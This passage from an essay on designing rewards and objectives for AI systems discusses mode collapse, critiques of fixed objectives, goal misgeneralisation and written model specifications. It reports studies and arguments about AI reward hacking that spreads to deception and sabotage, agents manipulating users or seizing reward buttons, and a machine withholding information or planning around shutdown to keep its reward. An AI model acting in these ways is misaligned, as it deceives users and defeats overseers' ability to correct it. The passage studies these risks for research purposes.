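*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims, by contrast, that reinforcement learning with a curriculum, a planned sequence of tasks, can take a model beyond its starting abilities. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) has evidence for both sides. It examines 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token, but got right after training. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. This supports Yue and colleagues, although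 such a result is easy to find in school arithmetic. The paper also reports that short training mostly improved the formatting of answers, while sustained training added a modest gain in reasoning.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. If the starting model finds a solution once in 10,000 attempts, it has only a 2.5% chance of finding it in 256. In a test with 256 attempts, the problem would usually appear to be beyond the model, and if training then made the solution common, the ability would look new. In a test with 100,000 attempts, the same training would seem only to have made an old ability more reliable. For a user who can make only 20 attempts, the ability is new in practice.

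As of 2026, studies of short training agree fairly well that most of the improvement comes from making existing solutions more likely, but whether longer or better-organised training goes further is unsettled. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change their result, and they found that training with 32 attempts per problem instead of 8 helped at high $k$. Their models had at most 32 billion parameters and answered each problem in a single turn. They expect more from agents that act, observe the result and try again, which can meet situations that no starting model would have written down.

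### Rewarding variety

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy changes the reward so that every good answer has the same probability at the optimum. The designer sets a threshold for "good", and the program picks the good answer $z$ that the starting model finds most likely. Every other good answer $y$ then receives

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

For two correct answers that start with probabilities of 60% and 40%, with $\beta = 0.1$, the rarer one gets a reward of 1.04 instead of 1, which is just enough to make them equally likely. In the experiment with 1s and 2s, many runs with this method, called MARA, produced both numbers about equally often and still gave correct answers.

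They also trained a small chat model on real requests and used a separate reward model to score quality. GRPO and RLOO in the table are standard training algorithms. MARA has two versions because the KL divergence depends on which model comes first.

| Training | Quality | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
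| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual penalty | 1.45 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, reversed penalty | 1.60 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA improved both the quality of answers and the number of different kinds, but it did not restore the variety of meaning that training had removed. One reason may be that it equalises the probabilities of whole texts, not ideas. If one joke has a hundred good wordings and another has one, the first still gets nearly all the probability. In a test on designing drug molecules, MARA found somewhat more high-scoring molecules, but their structures weren't clearly more varied.

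*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each reward by the current probability of the outcome, so that probabilities become proportional to rewards. If there were only two possible answers, worth 1 and 0.5, they would appear two-thirds and one-third of the time. The model keeps producing good alternatives, but it also keeps producing mediocre ones. If there were one excellent answer worth 1 and a thousand worth 0.5, the model would give the excellent one about once in 500 attempts.

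Other developers change the preference data. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DivPO, which selects answers that are both good and rare, and CRPO, which rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness. As in novelty search, someone still has to decide what counts as a difference, because a model rewarded for surprise may learn to tell the same joke with unusual words.

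Another remedy needs no training. Zhang and colleagues ask the model for five answers together with their probabilities. Across poems, stories and jokes, this scored 1.6 to 2.1 times as high on a measure of variety as an ordinary request for one answer. Much of the gain came from asking for several answers at once. For jokes, the score was 30.0 with single requests, 58.8 with a request for five jokes, and 62.5 when the request also asked for probabilities. Human raters also judged the jokes to be more varied.

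The basic version lowered quality somewhat, but less in larger models. Having the model reason before it answered avoided most of this loss, though another language model graded the answers. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety. Training has evidently not erased the other jokes, since users can recover some of them with the right prompt.

### When a narrow answer is the right one

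Users often have no use for variety. Jiang and colleagues sorted chatbot requests and found 26,070 that allowed many answers and 8,817 that did not. Someone who asks for the safe dose of a medicine wants the most reliable answer every time, and a model that occasionally gave an unusual one would be dangerous. A person who needs a sum done and can't check it should likewise prefer the trained model in the two-problem example.

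When a model's answers to an open-ended request lack variety, a single user may lose nothing. Someone who asks for one coffee joke and hasn't heard the model's usual one still gets a good joke. The loss comes when millions of people get the same one. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser in which AI help improved people's individual stories but made the stories more alike. Raters who see one or two answers at a time can't notice this similarity, so their approval doesn't penalize it.

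Variety is most valuable to someone who can try many answers and recognise a good one, such as a mathematician with a proof checker. It also matters when a model stands in for a population, as in a simulated survey, where its answers should vary as much as the population's do. A model that spread its answers evenly over every possible opinion would be as misleading as one that always gave the most common one.

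## Whether any fixed objective can be enough

People can repair a faulty objective by adding a penalty, a criterion or a reward for rare answers, but they then train the system on the repaired version as they did on the old one. Some critics argue that no such repair will be enough for very capable systems. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that no reward function, learned reward model or set of written principles can by itself produce robust alignment, meaning that a system keeps the same commitments when it gains new abilities, meets unfamiliar situations or acquires tools and resources. He accepts that these methods make present systems more helpful and less harmful.

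### Facts, plural values and changing circumstances

Spizzirri starts from David Hume's observation that facts alone never entail a conclusion about what ought to be done. Training data are facts about what people chose. A rater who prefers one answer may be acting on a deep conviction, a whim or a misunderstanding of the options, and the record looks the same in each case, so collecting more records doesn't settle which it was.

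Hume's point that facts alone can't establish values is widely accepted, and Mindermann and Armstrong proved something similar about inferring rewards from behaviour. But designers don't have to rely on data alone. They can add an assumption, for instance that people usually know what they want for lunch. Spizzirri answers that any such assumption is itself a value judgement, which is true, but it may be a good one. Hume's gap means that data can't prove an objective right, but it doesn't show that the objective is wrong. Children also learn right and wrong from what people say and do. Spizzirri holds up their development as a model for machines, so he can't consistently treat learning from such facts as hopeless.

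Spizzirri's next premise comes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common scale. If Berlin was right, people's values lack completeness, one of the conditions for representing preferences by a single reward. A designer could keep separate scores and discard only the options that are worse on all of them. Spizzirri replies that the system must still pick one of the remaining options, and can do so only by using hidden weights, choosing arbitrarily or asking a person every time. For example, a moderation system has to either leave a post up or take it down, even if free speech and safety have no common scale.

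Berlin's view is influential in philosophy but unproven. Even if it is correct, a human moderator faces the same three choices. The difficulty comes from having to act, so it applies equally to a system that acquired its values in some other way. Berlin's view does rule out an objective that settles every conflict without losing anything important.

The premise about changing circumstances bears most directly on fixed objectives. Spizzirri argues that a widely used system changes the world its objective was written for. Suppose designers train an assistant to get a user's explicit approval before doing anything important. Users grow attached to the assistant, partly because training favoured behaviour that wins trust, and they start approving things they would once have refused. The assistant still follows the rule, but the designers had in mind approval that nobody had cultivated. New ratings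 may not fix this if the raters can't tell the two kinds of approval apart either.

An objective could easily go out of date, but the argument depends on every objective doing so in some way that matters, and a few examples can't establish that. A ban on helping people make nerve gas will probably last longer than a rule about consent. People can also keep updating the objective. Spizzirri calls this a moving trap, because each new version has the old weaknesses. Whether updating is good enough depends on how fast circumstances change, how soon people notice, and whether they can undo the harm done in the meantime. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found something similar in their model, where revising a proxy worked only if the agent changed the world slowly.

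Spizzirri thinks the three problems are worse together because each workaround needs another problem solved first. Learning values from data requires the values to agree, weighing conflicting values requires grounds that data can't supply, and both require the concepts to stay fixed. This circularity is a good argument against a complete solution, but partial progress on one problem can still make the others easier.

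He proposes that values develop through interaction instead. He acknowledges that people would still have to specify the system's architecture, its training environment and the criteria for success. He considers the risks of this approach manageable because researchers can observe and measure them, but the same is true of reward hacking.

### Contracts that leave things out

Lawyers and economists have long dealt with instructions that don't cover everything. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Taken literally, it requires the farmer to deliver even if a hurricane has destroyed the crop, and the buyer to pay even if the peas are rotten, which neither of them intended. A complete contract would specify what happens in every possible situation, and people hardly ever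 write one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match the reasons contracts are incomplete to reasons reward functions are faulty.

| Why contracts leave things out | Why reward functions do |
|---|---|
| The parties can't think of every situation | Designers don't foresee every side effect |
| Thinking and drafting are costly | Design and engineering are costly |
| Nobody could verify whether a condition was met | No known method can learn from the right reward |
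| The parties plan to renegotiate | Designers plan to revise the reward |
| The parties expect a third party to settle disputes | Designers expect a third party to fill the gaps |

In the last two rows, people leave gaps on purpose because someone will know more later. Contract theory therefore gives a reason to leave an objective unfinished even when people could complete it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They support this with an analogy to contracts and decades of experience with them, not with a theorem about rewards. Their claim is also more modest than Spizzirri's, since incomplete contracts usually work. Law and custom supply the missing terms, so a court wouldn't make a buyer pay for rotten peas, and most farmers wouldn't ask for payment.

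The analogy is weaker when it comes to motives. A farmer who ignores an implied term may be sued or lose customers. A machine has no interests of its own and gets its goal from the designer, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that once it has started training on a reward that differs from what the designer intended, its goal can conflict with the designer's. If the machine expected people to rewrite its reward, it might withhold information to keep the current one.

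One proposal is to build AI systems that can work out implied terms as people do. Such a system would also need a reason to follow those terms. If that reason is a reward, someone has to specify how to tell whether the system followed them.

### The cost of agreeing on everything

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much communication it would take for people and machines to agree. There are $N$ agents, some human and some artificial, and $M$ objectives. Each objective gives a score between 0 and 1 to every state of a task, and no task has more than $D$ states. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages. They have agreed when, for every objective, their expected scores differ by at most $\varepsilon$ with a probability above $1-\delta$. Nayebi proves that rational agents can manage this with a number of messages

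$$T = O\!\left(MN^2D + \frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}\right)$$

where the $O$ means that the formula leaves out constant factors. Doubling the number of agents multiplies the first term by 4 and the second by 128.

For one person, one machine and one objective, the formula reduces to $D + 1/(\varepsilon^2\delta^2)$. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.1, the second term is 10,000. But a task that takes 40 yes-or-no facts to describe has about 1.1 trillion states, so $D$ is far larger than the second term. Agents who started with the same beliefs would need only about $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ messages, or 1,000 in this example, regardless of the number of states.

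This formula gives an upper bound on the number of messages needed, so fewer may be enough. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, also reports a lower bound. Once there are enough objectives or agents, the agents can't avoid the overhead of reaching agreement, however rational they are and however much computing power they have. He concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable and that people will have to agree on a smaller set of priorities.

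The proof is about agreement, which is neither sufficient nor always necessary for good behaviour. A person and a machine can agree on a bad estimate, and colleagues can work well together while disagreeing about a great deal. The result is therefore a serious obstacle to making a machine agree with everybody about everything, but it doesn't rule out a short, fixed list of important objectives. Nayebi recommends shortening the list.

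Nayebi also argues that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" when a task has very many states and people can check only a sample. If a harmful situation comes up once in a million cases, a random check of 10,000 cases will miss it 99% of the time, and a large enough task has many such situations. He recommends concentrating checks on the cases where mistakes would be most dangerous, which requires people to know roughly where those cases are.

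### Why a correct reward can produce the wrong goal

Even a correct reward function can lead to goal misgeneralisation, as with the robot that keeps carrying mugs to the left end of the table. Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before.

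The reward for taking the coin was correct. But going to the coin and going to the right-hand end always earned the same reward in training, so the agent had no reason to learn one instead of the other. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the failure less common. That fix is easy once someone has noticed the two possible goals, but much harder when nobody knows which goals the training has failed to separate.

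Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a reward strengthens whatever produced the behaviour just before it. Whether the trained system then seeks reward depends on what the training strengthened.

Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, describes how an agent's goals can differ from what its reward function rewards. An agent that plans ahead usually judges a plan by its value function, a learned estimate of future reward, because the real reward arrives only after it acts. People who have never taken a highly addictive drug often avoid it because they don't want to become addicts, even though the drug would be very rewarding. Similarly, an agent rewarded whenever someone presses a button may want the button pressed but not want to short-circuit the wire behind it.

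One commenter doubted that this would last, since a slightly smarter agent would work out where its reward comes from. Byrnes answered that nobody gets hooked on a drug just by understanding how it works. But he does expect an agent that has triggered its reward directly once to want to do it again.

If Turner and Byrnes are right, a capable agent won't necessarily try to seize its own reward signal, which is somewhat reassuring. But designers also can't assume that an agent trained on a good reward function has a good goal.

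*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, an Anthropic study from November 2025, suggests that a reward can affect much more than the behaviour it scores. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a language model information about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in environments from Anthropic's real training runs where such cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and also began to behave worse in tests unrelated to cheating at programming, including tests for deception and sabotage.

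In another version, the training instructions told the model that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated, but most of the wider bad behaviour disappeared. So the same reward for the same cheating had different effects depending on the instructions. The researchers had supplied the information and picked environments that a model could exploit, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

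### Rewards from the world, adjusted by users

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, think that rewards based on human judgement limit what machines can learn. An expert usually rates a health assistant's advice before anyone has followed it, so the assistant can't learn to give advice that works better than the expert would have guessed. They want to use grounded rewards, which measure what happened afterwards, such as a user's resting heart rate or exam results. People can still provide some of these measurements. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it tasted good, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

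No single measurement would suit every user, so they suggest a network that selects and combines measurements to fit the user's goal. The user's feedback then adjusts the combination. In the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum of measurements $x_t$ with weights $w$. If $H$ is the user's satisfaction, the scheme is

$$\pi_w = \arg\max_\pi E\Bigl[\sum_t w \cdot x_t\Bigr] \qquad w^* = \arg\max_w H(\pi_w)$$

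The agent looks for the best policy $\pi_w$ under the current weights, while a second process looks for weights that leave the user more satisfied. Suppose a fitness assistant's reward depends only on its user's step count, and it persuades her to walk at midnight. She complains that she is tired, and the second process gives more weight to sleep.

The weights change, but the user's satisfaction remains the objective. Silver and Sutton say in a footnote that one can view human feedback as a single overall reward function. Their scheme therefore still has a fixed objective, although it lets people correct the agent's working reward as they go. They argue that if a machine began turning everything into paperclips, people would show concern, and the reward would change before the machine had used up the Earth's resources. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees perfect alignment, and that agents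 acting on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to step in.

Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably learn mainly by reinforcement, but he expects this safety plan to fail. An agent rewarded for the user's step count could strap the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise. One rewarded for the user's satisfaction could pressure or manipulate the user into giving good reports. He imagines a reward with 100 adjustable weights. If every combination of weights leads a sufficiently capable agent to do something dangerous, a better way of choosing the weights won't help.

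He accepts that trial and error works today. When OpenAI's boat went round in circles, people could change its reward and retrain it. He expects this to stop working once an agent can foresee that people will switch it off or edit it, because the agent will then plan around them like any other obstacle. The paperclip example assumes that the machine lets people change its reward.

Byrnes also argues that such agents would be indifferent to people by default. An agent that sees a man queue for ice cream learns how to get ice cream, but it doesn't come to care whether he gets any. Most people care somewhat, because they have innate social drives. Language models pick up some of people's decency by imitating what people write. An agent that learned almost entirely from rewards would have neither source, so its reward function would have to supply the concern for others.

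The claim that every setting is dangerous is the weakest step. Byrnes supports it with examples and a challenge to write a reward he can't find a way to game. But he thinks a safe reward function probably exists, since whatever rewards the human brain uses have produced some people who are both very capable and kind. His examples also depend on an agent that can coerce or deceive its users. The two sides disagree mainly about whether people will have corrected the reward before agents can do that. Byrnes has since called for a field of reward function design, which would study, among other things, how the brain's rewards lead to compassion.

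In a September 2025 talk, Sutton said that politics drives part of the public fear of AI and recommended "decentralized cooperation" over a common purpose, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). His recommendation concerns how people and machines should live together, but it does not specify which reward would make a machine cooperate.

In a comment on Byrnes's essay, one reader argued that companies will have to solve reward hacking anyway, because a system that writes impressive papers with false results, or code that passes its tests and doesn't work, is of little use to them. Byrnes replied that a company could give someone a reward button to press only when they were sure of the result, for example once the profit was in the bank. The company could make money this way until the agent became able to seize the button. He doesn't think it would work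 for research on AI safety, where experts have disagreed for years about which arguments are sound, so the agent would learn to be convincing. The commenter thought that checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one. That is true of a formal proof, but much less clear for an argument about how a future system will behave.

### Putting the aim into words

Developers of language models also write down what they want in ordinary language. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of principles. A model then judges which answers follow the principles better, and these judgements provide the reward. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave and ranks instructions by source, so that OpenAI's basic rules come before a developer's instructions, which come before a user's. The constitution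 that Anthropic published in January 2026 gives more space to explaining its reasons. It has a few absolute prohibitions and otherwise relies largely on the model's judgement, with safety and ethics generally ranking above helpfulness.

An objective written in words can state strict priorities and exceptions that a weighted sum cannot, and it can leave gaps for a reader to fill. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about law and custom, so it may be able to supply implied terms much as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield hoped.

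Spizzirri objects that telling a model to be helpful and harmless gives it two principles that can conflict without saying which comes first. When an answer would be useful but dangerous, the model has to prioritize one. Training sets that priority in the network's weights, and nobody writes it down. He also argues that the model learns which answers count as compliant, not what the principles mean. The first objection also applies to human judges, who often have to rank conflicting principles. The second is closer to what Mahmoud and colleagues found when they trained a model with rubrics and a weak grader.

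When an objective is set out in a written document, much of the difficulty shifts to interpreting the document and grading answers against it. A document can still be better than a reward model, because people can read it, argue about it and amend a passage that led to a bad answer.

Researchers have begun to test how consistently models follow these documents. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on requests that force a choice between two reasonable principles. The models behaved clearly differently on more than 70,000 of these requests. OpenAI's models broke their own specification much more often on requests where they disagreed with one another. Language models that graded the answers against the same specification agreed only moderately about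 which ones complied. The study looked for hard cases, so the results don't show how often models break the rules in everyday use, but they suggest that the specification leaves a lot open to interpretation.

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) propose a weaker requirement, that a developer's model should satisfy the developer's own document when the developer's own model does the grading. They tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. A model and a grader that misread a rule in the same way would pass this test, so even after a perfect score, people would still have to check whether that reading matched what the document's writers meant.
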